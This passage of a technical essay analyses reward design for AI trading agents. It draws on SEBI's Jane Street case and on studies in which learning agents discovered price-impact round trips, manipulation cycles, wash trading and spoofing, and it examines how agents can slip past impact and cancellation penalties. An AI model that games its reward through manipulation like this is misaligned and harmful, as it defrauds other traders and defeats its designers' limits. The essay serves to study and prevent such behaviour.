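| Morning, until 11:47 | Bought 43.7 | Added positions equivalent to selling 321 |
| Afternoon | Sold 53.7 | Closed some positions and let others expire |
| Result for the day | Lost 0.6 | Gained 7.3 |

SEBI alleges that the morning purchases held up the index, which made calls expensive and puts cheap while the group was selling calls and buying puts. The afternoon sales then pushed the index down. SEBI found the same pattern on 14 other days. Over all 15 days, the group gained 39.1 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options and lost 2 billion on the shares and futures. SEBI also alleges that on three further days the group traded heavily near the close to move the index in favor of options it already held.

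A penalty based only on share trades could have included the large purchases at rising prices and the large sales at a loss that followed, but not the options that made the loss worthwhile. Assessing each company separately would also have been inadequate, because an Indian company in the group bought and sold the shares within the day, which foreign portfolio investors may not do, while the Singapore company earned most of the group's index-options profit over the period SEBI examined.

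If one agent had traded the shares and another the options, each rewarded for its own results, the share agent would have learned to avoid these trades. If the two had shared a reward, they could have learned the whole strategy.

### How strong the evidence is

Jane Street denies manipulating the market. In August 2024 it told SEBI that the trades were meant to "manage overall delta". Delta is the amount of the underlying asset that an options position is equivalent to, so the firm was describing a hedge. The morning purchases did offset about a seventh of the new bearish position. But according to SEBI's figures, the group was selling those shares from 11:49, while its bearish options position kept growing until about 13:53, so the sales added to its bet on a fall. The figures appear to cover only options expiring that day, and positions elsewhere could change this conclusion.

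Jane Street also disputes that its trades moved the index. Its lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the shares in the index rose when the firm sold (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). On 17 January the index opened about 1,550 points down after poor results from a large bank, then rose by about 600 points in the first eight minutes while the firm was buying heavily. Part of that rise may have been an ordinary recovery from the fall.

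SEBI's main measure of the group's influence does not show how much lower the index would have been without the group. For each trade, SEBI took the difference from the previous trade's price and credited it to whoever it held responsible. Added up over the morning and weighted by each share's place in the index, the differences credited to Jane Street's trades in the shares total 49,048 points upward, and those credited to everyone else total 49,194 points downward. Both totals are larger than the index itself, which never went above 47,213 that day, because the method counts the same small movements again and again as the price moves back and forth. The measure is still good evidence that the group kept buying at or above the last price.

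According to the firm's submissions, as reported in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026), two earlier surveillance reports, one by the exchange and one by a SEBI department, found no evidence of manipulation. The reports covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes 17 January. If the firm's description is accurate, investigators with access to the exchange's data reached different conclusions about some of the same trades.

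SEBI barred the group from the Indian market and ordered it to hand over 48.4 billion rupees of alleged gains, about 570 million dollars at the time according to Fortune (2025). The group deposited the money and SEBI lifted the ban, but by October 2026 Jane Street had not resumed trading there. In its current appeal, Jane Street is seeking order logs that include counterparties and timestamps. SEBI told the tribunal that the firm already had enough material and should explain its trades, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). On 21 October the tribunal reserved its decision on the request, and SEBI described the case as still under investigation, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). The tribunal has not ruled on whether the trades were manipulation.

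### What a rule covering several markets needs

A designer who wants a rule to cover linked markets has to estimate what the whole firm would gain if the agent moved a price. One way to write this is

$$G(\Delta) = \sum_k q_k\,\big[V_k(P + L\Delta) - V_k(P)\big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of price changes the agent's orders could plausibly cause in the markets where it trades. The matrix $L$ converts them into changes in all linked prices $P$. The firm holds $q_k$ units of contract $k$ (negative if it has sold them), and each is worth $V_k$. A rule that covers a single order book in effect sets $q_k$ to zero for every other contract. In the Bank Nifty case, the group's options just before noon were equivalent to a bearish position of 394 billion rupees, so a further 1% fall in the index would have gained the group roughly 3.9 billion rupees.

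The formula revalues each contract at the new price because a simple sensitivity such as delta can be misleading. The payout on Phillips's option was triggered at exactly 12.50 rand, so his gain from moving the rate depended heavily on whether the rate reached that level.

The positions $q_k$ have to cover every company and account the firm controls. Even SEBI had to work out which companies belonged together, starting from the janestreet.com domain they gave when they opened their trading accounts. *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that in September 2026 SEBI brought a case against two related entities that allegedly used alternating futures trades to distort the prices of smaller, less liquid shares and profit in options. Some exposures never appear in trading records, such as a loan whose terms depend on a share price.

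$L$ is easy to estimate for an index because the index's weights are known. For example, six banks made up 88% of Bank Nifty. Futures stay close to the price of the underlying shares because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. For more loosely connected assets, the designer has to estimate $L$ from past data, and the estimate may not hold on the unusual days when manipulation is most profitable.

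The rule should also refer to exposures instead of particular instruments. In February 2025 the exchange warned two Jane Street companies against holding large options positions while trading the shares or futures behind the index. SEBI alleges that on 15 May the group bought futures late in the day to lift a different index, Nifty, on which it held options that would gain from a rise. A penalty written for morning purchases of bank shares would have missed this. The formula above would cover both trading patterns if $L$ included both indices.

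Records from different markets also need synchronized timestamps. SEBI could compare Jane Street's share and options trades minute by minute, which is precise enough for a strategy that takes hours but too coarse for a decoy order that lasts 0.6 seconds. If two exchanges' clocks differ by a second, their combined records could place the profitable trade before the order that made it profitable.

No single party has all of these data. An exchange knows who sent every order on its own market, but not what those traders hold elsewhere. SEBI's analysis was comparatively easy because the shares, futures and options all traded on the same exchange. A regulator can demand records from several exchanges and connect the accounts, but only after the trades, and it may not share what it finds. SEBI withheld the counterparties' names from Jane Street, saying they were irrelevant because it had not alleged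 collusion.

So only the firm can calculate $G$ before an order goes out. It knows its own positions, including private contracts and loans, and can estimate the rest from public prices. This requires combining the same holdings that the designer removed from the agent's reward. It is safer for a separate program to store the record of these holdings and check the agent's orders, while the agent neither sees the holdings nor receives any reward from them.

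## Penalising price impact

Even if an agent's reward excludes the firm's other holdings, the agent can profit from moving a price by buying, pushing the price up and selling in the same market. An obvious response is to penalise price impact. The standard objective for executing large orders already does this because impact makes those orders more expensive.

### The standard execution objective

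The objective comes from *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* by Almgren and Chriss (1999). Suppose an agent has to buy $X$ shares over several periods, each of length $\tau$. It buys $q_k$ shares in period $k$, which leaves $x_k$ still to buy. It looks for the schedule that minimises

$$E + \lambda V.$$

$E$ is the expected cost compared with buying everything at the starting price, and $V$ is the variance of that cost. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much expected cost the trader will accept to reduce the variance. If impact is proportional to the amount traded, then

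$$E = \tfrac12\gamma X^2 + \varepsilon\sum_k |q_k| + \frac{\eta - \tfrac12\gamma\tau}{\tau}\sum_k q_k^2, \qquad V = \sigma^2\tau\sum_k x_k^2.$$

The first term is permanent impact. Each share bought raises the price by $\gamma$ dollars for the rest of the session. The second is a fixed cost of $\varepsilon$ per share, roughly half the bid-ask spread plus fees. The third is temporary impact. Buying $q_k$ shares in one period adds $\eta q_k/\tau$ to the price of those shares only. The small correction $\tfrac12\gamma\tau$ excludes each trade's own permanent impact from its cost. In $V$, $\sigma$ is the price volatility.

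To use this as a reward, the designer subtracts the actual cost of each trade and a risk charge of $\lambda\sigma^2\tau x_k^2$ in each period. When $\lambda$ is zero, the agent does best by buying equal amounts in every period. A larger $\lambda$ moves the buying earlier, since waiting exposes the agent to price changes.

The single order for 10,000 shares raised the midpoint by one cent. If that rise is permanent, $\gamma$ is 0.000001 and the first term is 50 dollars. The agent pays about that much however it divides the order into small pieces, because the price still rises by one cent over the course of the purchase, so the average share costs half a cent more.

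### Whose cost the impact term measures

Those 50 dollars are the agent's own cost. If other traders buy a million shares later in the session at the higher price, they pay an extra 10,000 dollars, and their sellers receive 10,000 dollars more. Neither amount appears in $E$, which would be 50 dollars even if nobody else traded all day. Penalising the price displacement itself would require an estimate of what the price would have been without the agent.

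Giving $E$ more weight does not help. In a round trip the agent ends with the holdings it started with, so its expected profit is $-E$. If the designer subtracts a further $wE$ as a penalty, the agent maximises $-(1+w)E$, and the same strategy remains the best one. When the round trip is profitable, $E$ is negative, so the penalty increases the agent's reward. Similarly, the decoy sell order saved the agent 200 dollars on its purchase, so counting execution costs twice adds 400 to its reward.

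An extra charge on the agent's losses also does little to deter manipulation when the profit comes from other trades. On SEBI's figures for Jane Street, multiplying the loss on bank shares and futures by ten would still have left the group with a net profit of 19.1 billion rupees.

Penalising impact costs discourages an agent from overpaying but does not stop it from selling at a price that its own purchases raised. Under the linear formula above, Almgren and Chriss find that the best way to sell a holding never includes buying, but this result depends on how the model represents impact.

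### Round trips that profit from impact alone

Huberman and Stanzl, in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, consider a trader who has no opinion about where a price is going but knows exactly how trades move it. They define price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit, which later work calls dynamic arbitrage. Unlike the legal definition, theirs requires neither deception nor intent and leaves out gains in other markets.

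Suppose that price impact is permanent and grows with the square root of trade size, so that trading one share moves the price by one cent and trading four at once moves it by two. An agent buys eight shares one at a time, paying 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 cents above the starting price, or 36 cents in all. It then sells four shares at 6 cents above the starting price and four more at 4 cents above, for a total of 40 cents and a profit of 4 cents. If impact were linear, each sale of four shares would lower the price by four cents, and the agent would receive only 16 cents above the starting price in total, a loss of 20 cents.

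A fee of one cent per share would turn the 4-cent profit into a loss, since the agent trades 16 shares in total. But if it buys 40 shares in the same way before selling, it makes 340 cents and pays 80 in fees. Huberman and Stanzl's general result also holds with per-share commissions, as long as the trader can make enough trades.

They prove that if permanent impact stays the same over time, only a linear form rules out these round trips. The price of each trade must also include at least half of that trade's permanent effect. Buying must move the price as much as selling does. If buying moved it more, an agent could profit by buying repeatedly and then selling the same amounts. If impact varies over time, even linear impact can be exploited. In one example, the price starts at 10, and each share bought in the first two periods raises it by 1. The trader buys one share at 11 and another at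 12, then sells both at 12 in a third period, when trades no longer move the price, for a profit of 1.

*No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact* (Gatheral, 2010) shows that if impact decays exponentially, as many models assume, it must also be linear to rule out profitable round trips. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016) extends the question to several assets, where trading one moves the price of another. A designer who checks each simulated market separately may therefore still miss a profitable round trip across two of them.

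Real price impact looks nonlinear. Itkin (2026), in *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact*, describes the square-root pattern for large orders as one of the most robust findings about markets. This pattern need not allow profitable round trips, because it describes an order's total impact and not necessarily the permanent part. In Itkin's model, a large order draws out hidden traders who take the other side. This produces roughly square-root impact over a range of sizes, but no round trip has a positive expected profit. In *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (2014), reversing a large order moves the price much more than simpler models predict, which removes the advantage of selling quickly.

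Duong (2025), in *An essay on price impact*, looked for profitable round trips in the order books of 82 Nasdaq stocks. Impact was close to linear, and for 47 stocks it grew slightly faster than trade size. The profitable direction is then reversed, so a manipulator would buy everything at once and sell one share at a time. To break even, a trader would need to buy 11,488 shares on average, worth about 223,000 dollars. Selling them one at a time would take about 27 times as many trades as normally occur in a day, and in the meantime the price could move or others could notice. Duong judges this impractical. The calculation also assumes the order book recovers immediately after the purchase, so real conditions are probably worse for the manipulator.

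### An agent that learned a round trip

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether an agent could find such a strategy if the market allowed one. Their simulated price follows

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v_t)\,|v_t|^{\delta} + \sigma\xi_t,$$

where $v_t$ is the amount bought in step $t$ (negative for a sale), $\theta$ sets the size of permanent impact and $\xi_t$ is random noise. The agent trades at $S_{t-1} + \kappa v_t$, so $\kappa$ sets the temporary impact. With $\delta = 0.1$, a trade twice as large moves the price permanently by only 7% more. Each session has 21 steps, and the agent must finish with no holdings.

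The agent's only inputs were its holdings, the time and the price, and it trained for 500 sessions. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a model-based trader that used the correct equations but had to estimate $\theta$, $\kappa$ and $\delta$ from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders before computing the best strategy. They tested the resulting strategies on 1,000 new sessions and repeated the model-based procedure 100 times. The table gives average profit in the model's price units.

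| Trader | High volatility (0.0168) | Middle (0.003) | Low (0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, 500 sessions | 0.0011 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Model-based, 500 orders | −0.5942 | −0.2562 | −0.1071 |
| Model-based, 5,000 orders | −0.4082 | 0.0001 | 0.0013 |
| Optimiser given the true values | 0.0048 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |

At high volatility, no trader made a profit distinguishable from chance. At medium volatility, the learning agent did, while the model-based trader lost money after 500 orders and roughly broke even after 5,000. At low volatility, the agent again made a reliable profit, but the model-based trader earned more after 5,000 orders. Errors in the model-based trader's estimates were expensive because it used those estimates to compute large trades, whereas the agent kept its trades small.

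The high-volatility setting is the realistic one, as the researchers took it from Microsoft's shares in April 2018. They designed the market to contain a profitable round trip, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often agents would find one in real trading. It does show that an agent can learn one without being given a model of impact.

The reward as printed also has a problem, because it credits the agent with $S_t v_t$ when it buys, although buying costs money. The trained agent bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last one. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first, which is equally profitable in this symmetrical market. In both versions, it first traded in the direction that was rewarded immediately, then had to reverse those trades because it was required to end with no holdings. It learned to trade in smaller amounts during training, so it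 was not simply maximising the immediate reward, but the evidence that it discovered how to exploit price impact is weaker than its profits suggest.

### How large a penalty would have to be

Tsaknaki and colleagues also derive a formula for the simplest version of the strategy, with one buying speed and one selling speed. From it, one can calculate what different penalties would do. The agent buys $\alpha$ units in each of the first $n$ steps, then sells everything at a constant speed in the remaining $m = T-n$ steps. Its expected profit is

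$$A\,\alpha^{1+\delta} - B\,\alpha^2,$$

with

$$A = \tfrac12\,\theta n\,\bigl[\,n + 1 - (m-1)\,(n/m)^{\delta}\,\bigr], \qquad B = \frac{\kappa\,n\,T}{m}.$$

$A$ captures the gain from permanent impact and $B$ the temporary cost. The paper's values are $T=21$, $\delta=0.1$, $\theta=0.0001$ and $\kappa=0.0003$. With 14 buying steps, $A$ is 0.0060 and $B$ is 0.0126. The most profitable speed is

$$\alpha^* = \left(\frac{(1+\delta)A}{2B}\right)^{1/(1-\delta)} \approx 0.226,$$

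for an expected profit of about 0.00052. The agent accumulates 3.16 units, and its buying raises the price by 0.00121. It then sells twice as fast for half as long, which lowers the price by only 0.00065.

Suppose the designer adds a penalty that doubles the quadratic cost $B$. The agent slows to about 0.104 units per step, and the strategy's reward falls to 43% of its earlier value. The firm's actual profit falls only to 69% of its earlier value, because the penalty is subtracted from the agent's reward and not from the firm's money. No multiple of this cost removes the incentive entirely. When $\alpha$ is small, $\alpha^2$ is much smaller than $\alpha^{1.1}$, so a slow enough version of the strategy always earns a positive reward.

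The risk charge $\lambda V$ has the same weakness, because variance also grows with the square of the position. Almgren and Chriss discuss an alternative based on the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the position. At the lowest volatility in the experiment, charging just over 5% of one standard deviation would make this 14-step strategy unprofitable. But the charge works only because the agent holds an unhedged position while it manipulates. If the agent hedges most of the risk and the reward takes the hedge into account, most of the charge disappears.

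A fee on every unit traded also grows in direct proportion to the amount traded, and a fee of about 0.00014 per unit stops the 14-step strategy. One test of the fee's effect on lawful trading is an agent that buys the same 3.16 units evenly over 21 steps and keeps them. In the model, this agent's expected cost is about 0.0028 before any penalty.

| Penalty in the reward | Share of the 14-step strategy's reward left | Added cost for the lawful buyer |
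|---|---|---|
| Quadratic cost doubled | 43% | 5% |
| Quadratic cost multiplied by 10 | 6% | 47% |
| Fee of 0.00014 per unit | None | 16% |
| Fee of 0.0003 per unit | None | 34% |

The smaller fee is not enough if the agent can choose how long to buy. The agent does best with 18 buying steps and 3 selling steps, which earns about 0.00104 and remains profitable up to a fee of 0.00026. Stopping every two-speed strategy requires a fee of about 0.0003. The fee would also have to rise with the length of the session. With 140 buying steps out of 210, the break-even fee is about 0.00135, nearly ten times as high as with 14 out of 21.

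These figures depend heavily on $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the square-root case, and the other values stay the same, the best two-speed strategy earns only about 0.00006. A designer who sets a fee from an estimated $\delta$ therefore has to allow for a large error. In the experiment, the average estimate from 500 orders at high volatility was 0.99, close to linear impact, although the true value was 0.1. A designer relying on that estimate would conclude that the market needed almost no fee.

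### Manipulation that repeats over months

*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) studies a slower form of manipulation. One institution trades with 20,000 retail traders, most of whom tend to buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The institution is a small neural network that decides each day how much to buy and sell. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly alters the network and favors the versions that earn the most over 2,000 trading days.

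The trained institution went through 8 to 11 cycles of manipulation. In a typical cycle, it bought for about 26 days, then bought and sold at the same time for 38 days to push the price up. It sold its shares over the next 130 days and waited about 28 days before starting again. Its average return was 37.7%, and the best of 20 runs reached 51%. Buying and holding the stock lost 33.4%, because the price tended to return to a fixed value. When the researchers retrained the institution on its return alone, without a bonus for completing cycles, it still completed 6 to 11 cycles.

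The simultaneous buying and selling is wash trading, which raises the price in the model by assumption. Zhou and colleagues removed this effect and ran the trained institution again. Its return was 39.7%, compared with 36.7% in the same test with the effect, and the number of cycles fell from 9 to 7.7. The difference in returns is small relative to the variation between runs, so a penalty that made the wash trades useless would not have removed the institution's profit. Because the researchers did not retrain the institution for this test, the result cannot show whether an agent would replace wash trading with another technique.

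They also removed the market's 10% limit on daily price changes, and the return barely changed, to 37.6%. The limit is a kind of hard constraint on impact, but it has little effect on a manipulator that spreads its purchases over weeks. A penalty based only on each day's impact would have the same weakness.

The title's claim that square-root impact is necessary is based on a simplified market with two equations, one for the price and one for the institution's holdings. In this version, square-root impact produces self-sustaining cycles even without retail traders, while linear impact does not. But the paper is inconsistent about linear impact in a market of retail traders alone, which is always stable according to the abstract but unstable at moderate levels of herding according to the main text. Zhou and colleagues also found strategies that were profitable with slightly less capital than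 self-sustaining cycles require. A designer should not assume that linear impact would make this kind of manipulation unprofitable.

### Training on recorded prices

An agent trained on recorded prices cannot learn to exploit its own impact, just as it cannot learn to use decoys. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, compared learning with and without price impact. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and recombines them, searched for the most profitable list of 800 actions, where each action was buying one share, selling one share or waiting. It tested the lists in a simulated market of 900 traders, many of whom followed recent price trends.

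When the program's trades affected prices, the best list bought heavily near the start. The trend followers kept pushing the price up after the program slowed its buying, and the program sold them its shares at a profit. When Mizuta fixed the prices in advance, as in a test on historical data, the program bought while the shares were cheap relative to their underlying value. Mizuta ran the search only once, and every list faced the same traders making the same random choices, so the program could in effect memorise the session. The experiment shows that manipulation can emerge without anyone programming it, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

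An agent trained on recorded prices therefore can't learn to profit from moving them, but it also doesn't learn how much large orders cost. It could learn to buy 10,000 shares at once because the recorded price stays the same. Developers can correct this by adding an impact formula to the recorded data, but some formulas make manipulation profitable again. A purely temporary impact doesn't, because each trade worsens the agent's own price and leaves later prices unchanged. Adding permanent impact makes the cost of large orders more realistic, but if the formula has the wrong shape, the simulator will contain profitable round trips like the ones above. Developers can search for these with an ordinary optimiser before training begins. An agent that keeps learning after deployment could still learn to manipulate the market, because its orders then move real prices.

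## Penalising cancellations and message traffic

A penalty on price impact applies to trades, but a decoy order misleads other traders without being executed. The exchange logs the order's cancellation, so a designer might penalise the agent for cancelling orders.

### The candidate terms

Suppose the agent cancels order $i$, which was for $v_i$ shares, stood $d_i$ cents behind the best price on its side of the book, and rested there for $\tau_i$ seconds. The main options are:

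| Term | Formula | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per cancellation | Subtract $c\,N_{\text{cancelled}}$ | Intent to cancel |
| Cap on orders per trade | $N_{\text{orders}}/N_{\text{trades}} \le \rho$ | Lack of interest in trading |
| Weighted charge | Subtract $c\sum_i (v_i/100)^a\,2^{-d_i}\,2^{-\tau_i/h}$ | The false impression the order gives |
| Minimum resting time | $\tau_i \ge \tau_{\min}$ for every cancelled order | Good faith, meaning a real risk that the order trades |

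The weighted charge grows with order size, and $a$ sets how steeply. It halves with each cent of distance from the best price and with each $h$ seconds the order rests before it is cancelled. The idea is that a large order near the best price influences other traders most, and that a quick cancellation suggests the agent was avoiding a trade.

### How often ordinary traders cancel

Traders in US stock markets cancel 97% of their orders before they are filled, according to *Algos gone wild* (Khomyn and Putniņš, 2021). *Fast and slow cancellations and trader behavior* cites earlier rates of 5% in 1990 and 9% in 1994–95. In that study's own data, from 2018, the rate was above 94%, and about half of all quotes lasted less than half a second.

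Rates also differ between stocks. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), measured activity on Nasdaq in April 2023. The table shows events per second when the volumes at the best bid and ask were roughly balanced. A market order trades immediately at the best price available.

| Stock | New buy limit orders | Cancelled buy orders | Market orders to sell | Cancellations per market order |
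|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 7.00 | 6.04 | 0.179 | 34 |
| Intel | 2.39 | 1.81 | 0.036 | 50 |
| Tesla | 4.63 | 3.48 | 0.635 | 5 |

A cap that suited ordinary trading in Intel would therefore be very loose in Tesla.

Most cancellations have innocent explanations. When a market maker quotes on both sides and one quote trades, it may want to move both, which means cancelling the other. Citadel Securities' *Why Restricting Cancel Rates Can Increase Bid Ask Spreads* (2021) points out that this alone produces a 50% cancellation rate. Many market makers also quote the same share on several exchanges. Malinova and Park (2017), in *"Modern" Market Makers*, found that after almost half of trades, a high-frequency trader cancelled an order on a different exchange within five milliseconds. Investors cancel too. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) describes traders who post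 a buy order, wait for a better price, then cancel and buy at the market price. Spoofers could also produce the same rapid cancellations.

Trained market-making agents routinely cancel orders. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent cancels old orders as part of its action at each step, and its running reward counts only the cash from trades. The agent in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) cancels and reposts orders whenever its target price changes. Its reward includes a penalty for holding inventory but none for cancelling.

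### Limits that exchanges and governments have tried

The London Stock Exchange allowed 500 quotes per trade in 2015, according to *Stochastic simulation framework for the Limit Order Book using liquidity motivated agents* (2015). EU rules that took effect in 2018 required exchanges to calculate each member's ratio of unexecuted orders to trades, by number and by volume, and to cap it. France in 2012 and Italy in 2013 introduced taxes on orders that high-frequency traders cancelled or changed within half a second, once such orders passed a set share of the trader's total. The European Parliament backed a minimum resting time of half a second for orders in 2012, but the final law left it out. Hillary Clinton proposed a tax on excessive cancellations during the 2016 US presidential campaign, but it was not enacted.

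The evidence on such measures mostly concerns liquidity, not spoofing. Khomyn and Putniņš attribute the growth in cancellations to the spread of trading across many exchanges and to cheaper monitoring of prices. They find that high ratios arise legitimately in volatile stocks and in those with small price increments. In an earlier version of the paper (2017), they conclude that taxes on messages would probably harm liquidity in some stocks and favour some exchanges over others. Citadel Securities likewise argues that limits on cancelling widen spreads, though as a large market maker it has a stake in whether they are imposed.

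The 2015 simulation tested a softer version of a cap by setting the cancellation rate to $1 - 1/q$ times the rate of new orders, where $q$ is the number of quotes allowed per trade. The simulated price was steadier at higher $q$, which the paper attributes to fewer cancellations. But the formula allows more cancellations as $q$ rises, so the result is hard to interpret.

### Comparing a decoy with a market maker

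Suppose a market maker posts orders of 100 shares at the best price and cancels fifty orders for each one that trades, about the ratio in Intel's book. With a spread of two cents, it earns about one dollar per trade. The agent buying 10,000 shares posts one decoy of 20,000 shares a cent behind the best ask, cancels it, and saves 200 dollars. A flat charge of two cents per cancellation takes all of the market maker's revenue and costs the agent two cents.

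A cap on orders per trade is no better. The agent sends two orders, the decoy and the purchase, and gets at least one trade, so its ratio is at most two, while the market maker's is 51.

Weighting the charge can reverse the ranking. The last column below gives the market maker's cost per trade if the designer sets $c$ just high enough to cancel the decoy's 200-dollar gain.

| Charge | Decoy pays | Market maker pays | Market maker's cost |
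|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $c$ | $50c$ | 10,000 dollars |
| Weighted by size | $200c$ | $50c$ | 50 dollars |
| Weighted by size and nearness | $100c$ | $50c$ | 100 dollars |
| Weighted by squared size and nearness | $20{,}000c$ | $50c$ | 50 cents |
| The same, with the decoy split into 200 orders | $100c$ | $50c$ | 100 dollars |

Weighting the penalty by nearness to the best price makes it less accurate here, because market makers quote at the best price and the decoy sits behind it. Weighting by resting time would help little, since many ordinary quotes last no longer than a 0.6-second decoy. Squaring the order size works well until the agent learns to split its decoy into small orders.

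The designer could respond by adding up the shares cancelled on each side over several seconds before squaring the total. To spare market makers, the penalty could apply only to the difference between the two sides. An agent could then avoid the penalty by cancelling an equally large order on the other side at a harmless moment within the same window. But an investor who was only trying to buy and kept moving its bid would incur the full penalty.

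The weights can be estimated from data. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a neural network on cryptocurrency order data to predict price movements from the size of new orders and their distance from the best price. A designer could penalise each cancelled order according to how far it shifts this prediction. This penalty would be closer to measuring what makes a decoy work, but genuine orders also shift the prediction. A recogniser trained on whole sequences could also take into account the purchase that followed the decoy.

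Each of these penalties depends on what the designer counts as a cancellation. Sarao allegedly replaced or modified many of his orders, and moving an order away from the best price can have much the same effect as cancelling it. A trader can also send an order that expires automatically, without a cancellation message.

### How large a fine a learner needs

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, looked for a cost that would make spoofing unattractive to a learning trader. In their model, the trader wants to build up holdings of two contracts in a rising market. It moves across a small grid where each square is a combination of holdings, and a shortage of sellers blocks one square. From one starting point, the trader needs four steps to reach its goal by going around the blocked square honestly, but only two if it spoofs to move the block. Each move costs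 1, honest or not, and the trader discounts future rewards by 5% per step.

At equal costs, spoofing was among the best actions in most squares. When Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised the cost of every manipulative action to 4.53, only honest actions remained optimal. They don't derive this number, but it follows from the model if the trader earns 1 in every period after reaching its target, because the spoofing route then breaks even with the honest one at a cost of about 4.52. If reaching the target earned twice as much, the break-even cost would be about 6.28, so a designer cannot apply a number from this grid to a real market.

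Making spoofing unreliable worked less well. Even when spoofing moved the block only 10% of the time, it was still among the best actions in some squares. The results were similar for pinging, which means posting orders and cancelling them almost instantly to find hidden buyers or sellers. Removing pinging from the best actions took a penalty of 4.91.

The model's main simplification is that the researchers labelled the manipulative actions in advance, so honest trades were never fined. In a real market, orders and cancellations carry no such labels. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) reviews a later simulation in which a trader rewarded only for profit discovered spoofing, provided it could place and cancel limit orders. In another simulation, a model that generated orders learned to spoof and to disguise the spoofing as market making.

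### A market maker that learns to spoof

Cartea and colleagues worked out when spoofing is the best strategy for a market maker that has no spoofing action. At each step, it knows its inventory and whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. Buy-heavy means that the volume at the best bid is more than twice the volume at the best ask. The market maker can post a small or large limit order on either side, trade one unit immediately, or do nothing. It cancels whatever has not traded by the next step. Its reward is

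$$u = Y - \alpha\,q^2,$$

where $Y$ is the change in its wealth, $q$ is its inventory after the step, and $\alpha$ sets how much it dislikes holding inventory. Each limit order that trades earns half the spread on average, and cancelling is free.

Suppose the market maker holds two units and wants to sell. If it posts a large buy order, the book becomes buy-heavy. Other traders then expect the price to rise and buy more often, so the market maker's next sell order is more likely to trade. But someone may sell to the large buy order first, leaving the market maker with three units. In the model, a large order always shifts the book toward its own side, and at most one unit of it trades.

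Let $p^a$ and $p^b$ be the probabilities that a sell order and a buy order trade within one step. Sell orders trade most often in a buy-heavy book (BH) and least often in a sell-heavy one (SH), and the reverse holds for buy orders. Given this ordering, Cartea and colleagues prove that some values of $\alpha$ make spoofing optimal if

$$p^b_{BH} < p^a_{BH} \quad\text{and}\quad p^a_{SH} < p^b_{SH}.$$

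The result applies to any algorithm that finds the best strategy in this model. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a book that fails them may still be unsafe.

Both conditions held for all six Nasdaq stocks they tested, whether the market maker acted every half second, every second or every five seconds. For Apple at one-second steps, the estimated probabilities were:

| Order | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
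|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10.5% | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| Buy | 22.0% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

García Arenas's doctoral thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (2025), restates the theorem with stricter conditions. One requires the highest probability for sell orders to be close to the highest for buy orders. Microsoft does not meet this condition at half-second steps, which leaves 17 of the 18 combinations of stock and step length.

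The evidence is weaker on how other traders react. Cartea and colleagues estimated these probabilities by tracking hypothetical one-unit orders through ordinary trading, where most books tilt because of genuine orders. Traders may respond less to a tilt caused by a decoy. When the researchers let large orders sometimes fail to tilt the book, the result still held at failure rates of 20% to 50% for most of the stocks, but only at 4% to 20% for Cisco and Intel.

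### Tolerance for inventory

A market maker that strongly dislikes inventory will not risk its decoy order being filled. As $\alpha$ rises, a market maker with units to sell moves through five choices: a small buy order, a large buy order, a large sell order, a small sell order, and an immediate sale. Spoofing begins with the large buy order, so it appears when $\alpha$ is fairly low. The usual inventory penalty in a market maker's reward therefore also partly deters spoofing.

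It is hard to rely on, however. Cartea and colleagues derive a level of $\alpha$ above which the agent never spoofs while it holds a position. For Apple at one-second steps, their formula gives a level of more than five times the spread, but they note that $\alpha$ has to be far smaller than the spread, or nobody would make markets. Spoofing may stop well below that level, but in simulations with Amazon's data, a market maker with $\alpha$ at about 1% of the spread still spoofed about 25 times in 50 five-second steps.

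In one case from the Amazon data, placing a large decoy order was optimal only when the market maker preferred that the order trade, because it could then resell the unit quickly in the tilted book. Such an agent would lack the intent to cancel that the American spoofing statute requires. The thesis calls this manipulation for a round trip and reserves "spoofing" for cases where the agent prefers that the order not trade.

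### What a cancellation charge would do in this market

A flat charge per cancellation would barely change the market maker's choice between small and large orders. In a neutral Apple book, the market maker already cancels 87% of its small sell orders after one second. It always has to cancel the rest of a large order, so choosing a large order raises the expected charge for that step by only about 15%.

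In the model, a charge on size separates the two cleanly because large orders have no purpose except to tip the book. In Apple's actual book, about 600 shares wait at each of the best prices, so another 600 on one side are enough to tip it. Cancelling that order costs $36c$ under the squared-size charge, less than the $50c$ that the market maker with small orders pays per trade. García Arenas finds that agents still learn to manipulate when they can post at several price levels, which gives them a way to respond to a charge based on nearness.

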